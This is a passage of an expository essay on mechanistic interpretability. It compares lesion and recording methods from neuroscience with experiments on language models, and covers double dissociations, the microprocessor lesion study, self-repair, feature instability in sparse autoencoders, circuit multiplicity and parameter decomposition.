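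Faithfulness also can't be the only aim, because a complete record of any network's multiplications matches its activations perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and agree that it is usually not a good one, since it is neither concise nor illuminating. Researchers need a much shorter explanation that people can understand, and Lillicrap and Kording doubted they would find one for most of what a network learns.

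Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope for such explanations the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its weak form, the principle is that people can understand most of the important behavior of systems like these. The two think mechanistic interpretability will fail if the principle is false, and they offer no argument that it is true. But if it is false, the damage would be smaller than they suggest. Researchers found the heads that choose between Mary and John, and the two steps from Dallas to Austin, without first establishing that most other behavior has a similar explanation. The principle matters more for the three-quarters of prompts on which Lindsey and colleagues' graphs gave no satisfying answer. Better tools might explain the model's behavior on those prompts, or that behavior might have no short explanation.

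## What experiments on single parts show about function

Molecular neuroscientists, mechanists and people who study language models disagree about which parts matter, but they collect evidence in similar ways. They remove or change a part and see what else changes, or they record its activity and see what that varies with. Holists doubt that either method shows what a part does. The oldest version of this argument concerns patients with brain damage. Neuropsychologists can't choose their patients' lesions, so they have had to think hard about what they can infer from a lesion.

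### Two readers and the inference to modules

Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* gives reading scores for two people, KT and WB, who had each lost part of the ability to read aloud. KT, whom McCarthy and Warrington described in 1986, read all regular and nonsense words correctly but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint". WB, whom Funnell described in 1983, read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest nonsense words.

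KT's case alone would be weak evidence that reading uses separate systems. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) compares this kind of case to a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. Running puts more strain on the knee, so nobody concludes that people have one joint for walking and another for running. Irregular words might likewise be harder to read. But if one system read everything and irregular words were the hardest items for it, no amount of damage should produce a patient like WB. Together the two patients form a double dissociation, from which many neuropsychologists inferred the two routes for reading that van Orden questioned, taking each route to be a module, or separate component.

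The inference requires each patient to outperform the other on one of the two tasks. Suppose light damage to a single system leaves one patient with 90% on task A and 70% on task B, while heavy damage leaves another with 20% on A and 40% on B. Each patient does better on a different task, but the one with light damage is ahead on both, so the scores could come from one system whose abilities decline at different rates. KT and WB meet the requirement, since KT was far ahead on nonsense words and WB, judging by the overall score, was far ahead on irregular ones.

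Even then, we don't learn what the separate parts are. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) point out that short-term and long-term memory might share a very large number of modules and differ in only two, one specific to each kind of memory. Patients could then lose either kind and keep the other, but this wouldn't reveal what those two modules do. KT's and WB's scores are also compatible with modules that work in sequence rather than in parallel.

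### Lesions in a network that reads

The inference also assumes that a system without separate modules could not produce the same scores. Researchers can test this assumption on artificial networks, because they know how the networks are built and can damage them repeatedly. *Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examined a network from *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993). Plaut and Shallice built the network to model a disorder in which people make errors of meaning, such as reading "forest" as "tree".

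The network learned to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds. Ten intermediate units connected the letters to the meanings. Ten "clean-up" units received activation from the meaning units and sent activation back, which pulled a roughly correct pattern of meaning toward the exact one. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words.

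Neuropsychologists had reported a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words. The patient CAV read 55% of abstract words but 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones. Plaut produced the same contrast in his network by removing different connections. Removing those between the letters and the intermediate units mainly impaired abstract words, while removing those to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, explain that concrete words benefited more from the connections that loop back to meaning because they have many features, while abstract words depended more on the direct route. A neuropsychologist who saw only the scores would infer separate modules for concrete and abstract words, but the network has no such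 modules.

Bullinaria and Chater seemed to reach the opposite conclusion, that double dissociations come from using networks that are too small. One of their networks had 16 intermediate units and had to copy a string of eight ones and zeros, but flip the last three digits if the first four were all the same. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the copying rule and 32 were exceptions. Removing one intermediate unit caused errors on 0.9% of the rule-following strings and 50% of the exceptions. Removing another caused errors on 50% of the rule-following strings and 25% of the exceptions. Neither unit had an identifiable function, but the network was so small that a single unit could have a large effect.

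When Bullinaria and Chater tested larger networks in 1995, only one kind of dissociation remained, in which the exceptions were impaired. Bullinaria explains this by the weighted sum that reaches each output unit. Suppose the sum must exceed 2.2 for an answer to count as correct. In a small network, a sum of 4 might consist of 7, −5 and 2, so losing one connection could change it to −3 or 9. In a large network, each connection contributes little, and removing half of them roughly halves every sum.

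Regular items end up further past the threshold because training on one of them also helps the others. Suppose the threshold is 3, a regular item has a sum of 10, and an irregular item has a sum of 4. Removing half the connections leaves sums of 5 and 2, so only the regular item stays above the threshold. Damage that shrinks all the sums in proportion can never eliminate the regular item first. For this to hold, the networks need tens or hundreds of times as many intermediate units as the task requires.

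Bullinaria sees no conflict with Plaut's result. Plaut damaged two places in his network, and the two kinds of words depended on those places to different degrees. When the damage is confined to either place, the network behaves like the larger ones, in that the items that start furthest from the threshold last longest. Bullinaria concludes that he and Plaut disagree only about whether to call the two places modules, and he would prefer that people stop using the word.

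The link between the place of damage and the deficit may be looser than this. According to Malharin and colleagues, random damage to either place in Plaut's network could produce either deficit, although each place produced one deficit more often. They built a simpler network with no intermediate units, trained ten versions, and made ten damaged copies of each at every level of damage from 10% to 80% of the connections. Damage to the connections between spelling and meaning usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level some copies did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units hurt concrete words more in all but a few borderline copies.

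However, Malharin and colleagues counted any difference between the two kinds of words, and some of a hundred random lesions will produce a difference in the less common direction by chance. Juola and Plunkett (2000) argue that apparent double dissociations in a single network can be the two tails of a bell curve. Neuropsychologists face this problem too, because the patients who become famous are those with the most extreme scores. Plaut had a similar concern about studies of single patients, because lesions of the same size in his network differed in their effects.

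Bullinaria also produced a double dissociation in a large network with no specialized parts. During training, he presented irregular items about 30 times as often as regular ones, so that their frequency offset their irregularity. Light damage then hurt the regular items more, while heavy damage hurt the irregular ones more. This reversal came at different rates depending on whether he removed units or connections, so he could find two damaged networks that each did better than the other on one kind of item. Such a balance is plausible in real languages, because irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often.

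Learning can also go wrong in contrasting ways. McClelland and Lupyan trained a single network to form the past tenses of verbs, and it got all of them right. With 80% of its connections removed before training, it learned 75% of the regular forms and 22% of the irregular ones. When the regular ending was missing from 60% of the examples, as if a child had failed to hear it, the network learned 38% of the regular forms and 97% of the irregular ones. Two groups of children with these scores would look like evidence for separate systems for regular and irregular verbs.

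Double dissociations are still evidence for separate modules, but they are weaker evidence when a model without separate modules can reproduce them. The dissociation between KT and WB is fairly strong evidence, because Bullinaria reports that single-route reading networks reproduce KT's difficulties, including the tendency to pronounce irregular words as if they were regular, but not WB's. Chater also recommends judging each case on its merits, together with other experimental and computational evidence.

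### A chip with Donkey Kong transistors

In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. He imagined his colleagues buying many identical radios, shooting them with small metal particles, and recording which broken component went with which fault. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did a version of this on the MOS 6502, a processor that ran the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, Atari's early games console. Engineers had already photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed 3,510 of its transistors and their connections accurately enough to run games in simulation.

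Jonas and Kording chose this chip because they knew what a good explanation of it looks like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. An instruction might add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip. The part that adds consists of one-bit adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. They wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead someone to this description.

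Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviors. They disabled each transistor in turn by fixing it in the "on" state, and counted a behavior as lost if the game never drew its first picture.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
| --- | --- |
| No game lost | 1,565 |
| All three games lost | 1,560 |
| Two games lost | 200 |
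| One game lost | 186 |

(The counts add up to one more than 3,510.) No transistor in the chip is specialized for Donkey Kong, though a careless investigator could report finding some that are. The 186 perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that presumably only one of the three games needed in order to start. A fourth game might need them too.

Jonas and Kording then tried other standard methods, including an analysis of the wiring that sorted the transistors in one region into types. Some types matched real uses, such as holding a value between ticks of the chip's clock. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The groups reflected a mixture of local and global wiring, and they did not explain how the chip computes.

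Jonas and Kording also recorded when each transistor switched from off to on, as neuroscientists record a neuron's spikes. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, meaning their switching rate varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Neuroscientists might report a neuron with this property in a paper on vision. Jonas and Kording knew that the five transistors shown in their paper did not directly control the pixel's brightness, and they suspected that the tuning reflected different stages of the game.

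The transistors did not work independently, although pairs of them were only weakly correlated. In a sample of 64, far more switched together than would have if they were independent. Neuroscientists find similar statistics in brains and sometimes draw conclusions from them about how neurons interact, but in the chip very simple interactions produced these statistics.

Analyses of larger areas did somewhat better. Averages over parts of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, though the rhythms were by-products of the computation. Another analysis tested whether past activity in one area helps to predict activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction. A third method summarized the activity of all the transistors as six patterns. Some followed the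 clock, and one followed the signal for reading or writing memory. These signals are real, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the chip adds two numbers.

One could object that whether Donkey Kong starts is a poor choice of phenomenon for studying a processor, because starting a game involves a great many operations. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They write that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, and that someone who already expected an adder could have searched for one.

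Suppose a lesion prevents the adder from carrying ones. In binary, 3 + 4 is 0011 + 0100, which needs no carrying, so the damaged chip still gives 0111, or 7. But 3 + 5 is 0011 + 0101, and without carrying the result is 0110, or 6 instead of 8. An investigator who had thought about how addition works could choose these sums and learn what the damaged part contributes, which they could not learn by only watching whether games start. Similarly, the reading patients are informative because psychologists chose irregular and nonsense words to test ideas about how reading works.

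Jonas and Kording reply that neuroscientists can rarely find a task that uses only one kind of operation in a brain. This seriously limits which experiments are possible, but it doesn't show that experiments on parts are hopeless. Their results count most heavily against the idea that enough data and standard analyses will reveal a mechanism without any hypothesis about it. Jonas and Kording tested only whether a game started, so we don't know how much a damaged chip's errors would have revealed.

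In artificial networks, too, what a part responds to can differ from what it contributes. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues found that units in image classifiers that responded selectively to one kind of object were not especially important for the network's performance. But David Bau and colleagues found units in an image-generating network that corresponded to trees, and removed trees from its pictures by switching those units off. A selective response is therefore a reason to test whether a unit matters, but doesn't establish that it does.

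### When the rest of the system responds

Unlike a chip with disabled transistors, a brain reorganizes itself around damaged parts. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes an example that Bence Ölveczky's group found by accident. The group had trained rats to press a lever in a particular pattern. When the researchers injected a drug that temporarily silences neurons into the motor cortex, the rats could no longer do it. During one injection, Ölveczky accidentally damaged a rat's motor cortex, so he decided to destroy the area permanently with a toxin and compare the effects.

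Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, report that animals lost skills when a brain region was temporarily silenced, but recovered them on their own after the region was permanently destroyed. In songbirds, for example, silencing a small region called Nif badly disrupted courtship song, but birds whose Nif had been destroyed sang normally again within days. Recordings showed that silencing Nif also disturbed activity in HVC, a region that receives signals from Nif and helps to control the song. After a permanent lesion, HVC's activity gradually returned to normal, apparently because neurons adjust their activity to a loss of input. Temporary silencing had therefore made Nif look necessary for singing, even though HVC could function without it.

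Permanent lesions can mislead in the opposite direction. The frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain can each trigger quick eye movements. The primer *Methods matter* explains that an animal soon recovers if it loses only one of them but has lasting trouble if it loses both. Someone who destroyed only the frontal eye field and tested the animal a month later might conclude that that area plays no part in eye movements.

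Recovery of a behavior need not mean that the original mechanism has recovered. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in the HVC of songbirds. This disrupted the song for 30 to 90 days. The song then became very similar to the original, but some activity in HVC remained abnormal. Recordings from these birds would show how the altered circuit produces the song, which may differ from how the intact circuit produced it.

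A system's response to disruption can also reveal how it is organized. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Nuo Li and colleagues trained mice to wait briefly before making a movement. During the wait, neurons in the motor cortex of both hemispheres showed activity that predicted the movement. The hemispheres might have maintained this activity independently or depended on each other. When the researchers briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to what it would have been without the silencing. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Apparently, either hemisphere can maintain the plan for the movement and use it to restore the other, which the researchers could not have learned by silencing only one side.

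Artificial networks with fixed weights can respond to damage within a single run, though they can't heal over several days. Removing a head changes the inputs to later components, which can change their outputs. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers from a language model and found that later layers made up for part of the loss, even though nobody had trained the model to cope with missing parts. They called this the Hydra effect, and it is now usually called self-repair. The backup name movers in GPT-2 were an earlier example, but only for one kind of sentence.

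In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed single attention heads from models in several families and tested the models on ordinary text. They found self-repair in every family, but it was incomplete and irregular. On some texts the other components restored little of the removed head's direct contribution, and on others they overcompensated.

One cause of this compensation is rescaling, which doesn't require another part to substitute for the one removed. A transformer rescales its activations to a standard size before it computes its final scores. Suppose the final activations are (6, 8), which have length 10, and the score for "Mary" is the first number divided by the length, or 0.6. If we remove a head that contributed (3, 1), the activations become (3, 7). With the old length, the score would be 0.3. But the new length is about 7.6, so the score is 0.39, and rescaling alone has undone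 almost a third of the loss.

A second cause of self-repair is that some late components lower the score of a word when earlier ones have raised it a lot. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score for "Mary" and a later component subtracts 1 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. In 2023 Callum McDougall and colleagues showed that a head in GPT-2 small lowers scores this way, and that this accounted for 39% of the self-repair on a task with names.

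In 2024 Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark deleted single layers from language models or swapped neighboring ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy without retraining. A small drop in accuracy doesn't show that a part does little in the intact model, because later components may compensate for its loss. Researchers can measure this self-repair more easily in a language model than neuroscientists can in a brain. They remove an attention head while holding every later component at its original value, then repeat the test and let those components respond. The difference between the two results is the amount of self-repair.

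### From relevance to role

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a well-known test, mutual manipulability, for whether something is part of a mechanism. Researchers must be able to change the phenomenon by changing what the part does, and to change what the part does by changing the phenomenon. A mouse's hippocampus meets both conditions, because silencing it impairs the mouse's performance in the water maze, and putting the mouse in the maze changes the activity of its hippocampus.

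The second direction helps exclude things that a phenomenon needs but are not part of its mechanism. For instance, the processor can't add if we stop its clock. But the clock ticks at the same rate whether the chip is adding or doing something else, so it is a background condition for addition and not part of the adder.

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected that nobody can change a whole without changing some of its parts, so experiments that change the whole to see how a part responds are not interventions on a separate cause. Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich answered in 2021 that researchers can treat a phenomenon as a process with an input and an output, and count as parts whatever carries causal influence from the input to the output. This works well for language models, where researchers change the prompt and see whether an attention head's output changes, then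 change the head's output and see whether the next word changes.

But a part can pass the test while its function remains unknown. A transistor may be active in one game and not in another, and the first game may fail without it. The transistor is then relevant to that game, but we still don't know whether it helps to add, store a number or read from memory. Similarly, the experiments on CREB showed that the protein matters for lasting memories, but not what the memories contain.

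Hu and colleagues divide the remaining work into several inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. They first warn against assuming that a system uses whatever information an observer can find in it. Researchers often train a probe, a small program that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare probing to studying the ripples made by wooden letters thrown into a pond. With good enough equipment, one might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not use the word for anything. The same problem arises in the human visual system, where researchers can identify an object's category from activity in many areas, but only some of that activity predicts how people will categorize it.

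Researchers have to change the information inside a network to find out whether the network uses it. In 2021 Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues tested BERT, an earlier language model, on sentences such as "The keys that the man found are old". A reader has to skip the clause "that the man found" to choose "are" instead of "is". The researchers trained probes to tell from BERT's activations whether a word was inside such a clause. They then altered the activations as little as possible to change the probes' answers. When the altered activations wrongly placed the verb inside the clause, BERT made more agreement errors, which is the expected result if BERT uses this information to find the subject.

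Knowing that a network uses some information doesn't establish what operation a part performs on it. Hu and colleagues distinguish these as causal relevance and causal role. In Otchy's experiment, Nif was relevant to singing because silencing it ruined the song, but that effect came largely from the disturbance in HVC. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state the operation they think a part performs, then work out where and when the effects of an intervention should appear and what should stay the same.

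Parts with the same roles can still be organized differently. Li's experiment began with two hemispheres that appeared to have the same role, and tested how they depended on each other. Hu and colleagues add that all these inferences depend on how researchers measure. If a head's output is always close to 5, whatever the sentence, replacing it with 0 could disrupt the model badly, because later components have adapted to a value near 5. Replacing it with its average would change almost nothing. The first result shows that the model relies on the constant, and the second shows that the head's output carries little information about the sentence. A researcher who reports only the first will probably overstate the head's role.

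### An experiment that could support a claim of function

The sentence about the plumber shows what a better experiment requires. Suppose an investigator has found a head that affects whether the model treats "lead" as a metal. It might carry information from "plumber" or from "melted". She can replace the head's output at "lead" with its average, or with its output from a slightly different sentence, and see what the model writes next:

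| Replacement for the head's output | Prediction if it carries "plumber" | Prediction if it carries "melted" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its average over many sentences | Metal becomes less likely | Metal becomes less likely |
| Its output from "The singer melted the lead" | Metal becomes less likely | No change |
| Its output from "The plumber took the lead" | No change | Metal becomes less likely |

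The first row is an ordinary ablation, and both hypotheses predict the same result for it. She chose the sentences in the other two rows so that the hypotheses predict different results. If "metal" becomes less likely in all three rows, the head may carry both words or something about their combination, and she needs to test more sentences to find out which.

Several controls would strengthen the result. She should repeat each test with later components held at their original values, to see how much of the head's effect is hidden by self-repair. She should also check that the change doesn't affect other things, such as the grammar of the continuation. If some heads might back each other up, she should remove them together as well as separately, just as Li silenced both hemispheres. She should also try other trades and other ambiguous words, because a head that works this way only for plumbers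 has a much narrower function than her hypothesis implies. If all the results fit her hypothesis, she has good evidence for what the head does in sentences of this kind, but not for what it does elsewhere.

The question remains whether these methods can be trusted. Nobody knows the true circuits in a trained language model, so a convincing explanation of what a head does may survive only because no one can check it. Jonas and Kording suggest testing methods on systems that people already understand, and this can be done with transformers. Millière and Buckner describe RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to the operations of a transformer. Engineers can write a program in RASP, such as one that counts how often each letter occurs in a word, and translate it into the weights of a working network. They can then give someone else only the weights and compare the circuit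 that person finds with the real one.

These networks are much tidier than trained ones because the translation usually gives each piece of information its own place. Other researchers have tried to make the test more realistic. Daniel Friedman and colleagues (2023) train transformers under constraints that let them be converted back into readable code. Rohan Gupta and colleagues (2024) train networks to follow a known circuit while keeping their weights more like those of ordinary models. If a method fails on such networks, there is little reason to trust what it finds in a language model. Success is weaker evidence, because researchers decided in advance what the parts of these networks would be.

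## Whether a trained network has one correct set of parts

An ordinary trained network, unlike one built from a RASP program, comes with no list of its parts. If two investigators divide it differently, one may be wrong, both may be right for different purposes, or the network may not have the kind of parts they are looking for.

### Why units and attention heads often fail as parts

Superposition can make a single unit respond to several unrelated features, as in the earlier example with plumbing, music and cooking. What a unit responds to can also depend on an arbitrary choice of directions. The middle columns of the table show the activations of the two units in that example, and the last two columns show them after we rotate all three directions by 90 degrees.

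| Subject of the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1, turned | Unit 2, turned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plumbing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Music | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | −0.5 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | −0.5 |

If we turn the detectors as well, they give the same answers as before. But unit 1 used to separate plumbing from the other two subjects, and now it separates music from cooking and ignores plumbing. Someone who studied only unit 1 would describe two equivalent networks very differently. Transformers have this freedom in the lists of activations that their layers add to. They have less of it where a function such as replacing negative numbers with zero applies to each unit separately, so single units have a better claim to be parts there. The company Goodfire has recently argued that many of those units are interpretable after all, according to Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron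 Circuits Unique and Transferable?*

Training favors superposition when features are rare. Suppose each of the three is present with probability *p*, independently of the others, and its detector should then give 1 and otherwise 0. A network that reserves one unit for plumbing and one for music, and always answers 0 for cooking, has an expected squared error of *p*. With the three directions, the error is 0 if at most one feature is present, 0.5 if two are, and 3 if all three are, so the expected error is

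0.5 × 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + 3*p*³ = 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³.

If *p* is 0.05, this is about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for the reserved units. If *p* is 0.6, it is about 0.86, compared with 0.6, so the reserved units are better.

Attention heads have worked better as parts, as the circuit for Mary and John showed, but a single computation can also span several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weights of a small language model into simple components and found that none of those involved in computing attention scores lay entirely within one head. Neuroscientists have had similar trouble with single cells. Hu and colleagues cite a 2013 study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still tell from the population's activity which task an animal was doing after leaving out the neurons that responded selectively to it.

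### Features that depend on the size of the list

Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would find the right parts instead. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) called such parts "canonical" units and defined them as unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into simpler units). They compared eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features each, for the same layer of GPT-2 small.

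The researchers tested for completeness by inserting features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some insertions improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. For example, an autoencoder with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the autoencoder with 768 had no similar feature.

To test whether features are atomic, researchers trained another autoencoder on the feature directions themselves. It approximated each of 49,152 features with an average of about four simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein was split into features for science, famous people, German, and a few others. The simpler features also resembled those of a small autoencoder trained directly on GPT-2. But they accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein feature may contain information that its simpler features don't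 capture.

The penalty on total feature strength can explain why such combinations appear. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions of length 1. To describe a blue square, an autoencoder can use both features at strength 1, for a total of 2, or a single "blue square" feature halfway between them at strength 1.41. The single feature incurs a smaller penalty, so an autoencoder with enough features available will learn one for each combination. With three colors and three shapes, it would have nine features instead of six, even if the network always handles color and shape separately.

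A feature that splits into finer ones is less worrying. In a 2023 study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, a feature for text in a certain computer encoding split into three in a larger autoencoder, one of them for digits. Biologists likewise divide tissue into cells and cells into smaller bodies, and both divisions are real. But the "blue square" feature exists because the autoencoder's training rewarded it, and researchers can't tell from the feature alone whether the network uses it.

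### Changing only the random seed

The seed is the number from which a computer generates an autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of a model with 160 million weights. They used the same texts in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired each feature in one with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if its direction was within about 45 degrees of its partner's, both for detecting the feature and for rebuilding the activations. (This is fairly close, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always almost perpendicular.)

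Only 42% of the features were shared between training runs. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion weights, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for the smaller model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Being easy to interpret is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a list of features is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not the complete list that the model uses. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting how many features recur across seeds when evaluating an autoencoder.

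In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. (The study's matching rule is looser than Paulo and Belrose's, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.) The unstable features mostly responded to things like punctuation and word fragments. Removing them damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they are active.

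Individual unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered nearly the same subspace, a region with fewer dimensions than the full activation space. Similarly, two people can use different axes to describe where a house is. One says it is 3 kilometers east and 1 kilometer north, while the other says it is 2.83 kilometers northeast and 1.41 kilometers southeast. Both descriptions are exact, and both pairs of axes cover the same flat piece of land, even though they have no direction in common.

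To check that this could happen to autoencoders, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a feature from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. This shows that crowding features into a small subspace is enough to make them unstable, but not that all unstable features in GPT-2 arise this way.

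They also trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Very few features were stable, yet an automatic labeling method could still give some features labels that scored well. Stability therefore separates a trained network from an untrained one in a way that plausible labels do not. But stability also depends partly on the type of autoencoder. Autoencoders with the simple penalty for using features had a much higher share of stable features than the others, 81% in one case, but reconstructed the activations less accurately, so an autoencoder can give consistent results without describing the network well.

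### How many circuits explain one behavior

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests for a circuit would single out one explanation if researchers could check every candidate. They trained a very small network, with two inner layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first listed the ways to keep some units and connections and delete the rest, and found 85 circuits that still got every answer right. They then tried to read each unit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", and accepted a reading if the unit's activations separated cleanly into the gate's zeros and ones. The 85 circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or roughly 45,500 in all.

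Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to its location in the network. One can compute the answer as "at least one switch is up, but not both", for instance, or as "the first is up and the second is down, or the reverse". The researchers took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of units that behaved like their intermediate steps. A match had to hold when they replaced the units' activations with those from other inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

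As the inner layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic problems at once reduced the number, up to about four problems. This suggests that the counts are high partly because a problem with only four possible inputs puts few constraints on an explanation.

The tests used to find a circuit can also produce more than one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two units, A and B, which both copy an input. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. If we delete B, A alone still gives the right output, and if we delete A, B does. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle the matter, because A alone and B alone are the same size. But suppose we hold the input at 0 and set B to 1. The network's output becomes 1, while the circuit that contains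 only A predicts 0. Only the circuit with both units predicts the result of every such experiment. Deleting units led to a tie because it showed which parts are enough for the behavior, and the network uses more parts than that.

A similar mistake is possible in language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for sub-networks that can choose between Mary and John with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two sub-networks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the total, and shared only 96. Both chose the right name every time. Chen and colleagues conclude that each is one valid mechanism among many, and that researchers should not claim a search has found *the* mechanism for a task.

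Their results show that a sub-network can be sufficient without being unique. I would not infer that GPT-2 normally uses both, and their data give a reason to doubt it.

When they removed the first sub-network and kept everything else, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, about as often as by guessing, even though nearly all of the second sub-network was still in place. Setting 96% of the connections to zero also puts a model in a state it never enters in use. In 2020 Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues found that untrained networks with random weights contain sub-networks that classify images well. A large enough network may contain many sub-networks that could do a task but that the network doesn't use for it.

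Circuits with different structures can also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and should continue with "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits differed in structure, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks known to use separate components for two rules, so they can detect real differences.

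The agreement may not hold when researchers vary other choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. A shared core is good evidence about a network only if it also appears when the method changes.

Yavuz measured this kind of redundancy among single units. He gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris. He replaced the activations of 12 selected units with their values from a question about the first step alone, which usually made the model prefer "France". He tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that replacing between one and eight units was enough to change the answer, depending on the question and the model. For some questions, two subsets with no units in common could each change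 the answer. This happened for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another, and 7 of 8 in the third.

These subsets may all be parts of one mechanism, because the effects of the units roughly added up. The units resemble twelve people pushing a car. Any four of them might be enough to move it, but the group is best described by how hard each person pushes.

### Dividing the weights

Autoencoders divide a network's activations, but the weights do the computing. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) therefore proposed looking for mechanisms in the weights, since that is where gradient descent puts them. The method, called parameter decomposition, writes the weights as a sum of simpler components. A table of four weights shows both the idea and the difficulty:

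| Weights | First division | Second division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0; 0, 2) | (2, 0; 0, 0) + (0, 0; 0, 2) | (1, 1; 1, 1) + (1, −1; −1, 1) |

The semicolon separates the weights of the first output from those of the second. In the first division, each component handles one input. In the second, one component handles the sum of the inputs and the other handles their difference. Both divisions add up to the same weights, so we can't choose between them from the weights alone. But if the inputs are usually (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first division needs only one component at a time and the second needs both. If they are usually (1, 1) or (1, −1), the reverse is true.

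Bushnaq and colleagues set four criteria for a good division:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
- As few components as possible matter for any one input.
- The components that don't matter for an input can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output much.
- Each component is simple.

Earlier versions had similar aims. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the first version estimated components' effects to select a fixed number of them per batch of examples, while its successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), learned to predict which components matter. Bushnaq and colleagues made the third criterion stricter by searching during training for the most damaging combinations of supposedly irrelevant components.

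This criterion discourages the splitting that affects autoencoders. Suppose the method divided one mechanism into ten near-copies, each for a slightly different kind of text, and marked only one as relevant at a time. The criterion requires that switching on the other nine make no difference, but doing so would make the output far too large.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The method used about 10,000 components, of which about 205 mattered at any one position in a text. The total hardly changed when they allowed anywhere from half as many to four times as many components, whereas the number of features in transcoders grew roughly in line with the number allowed.

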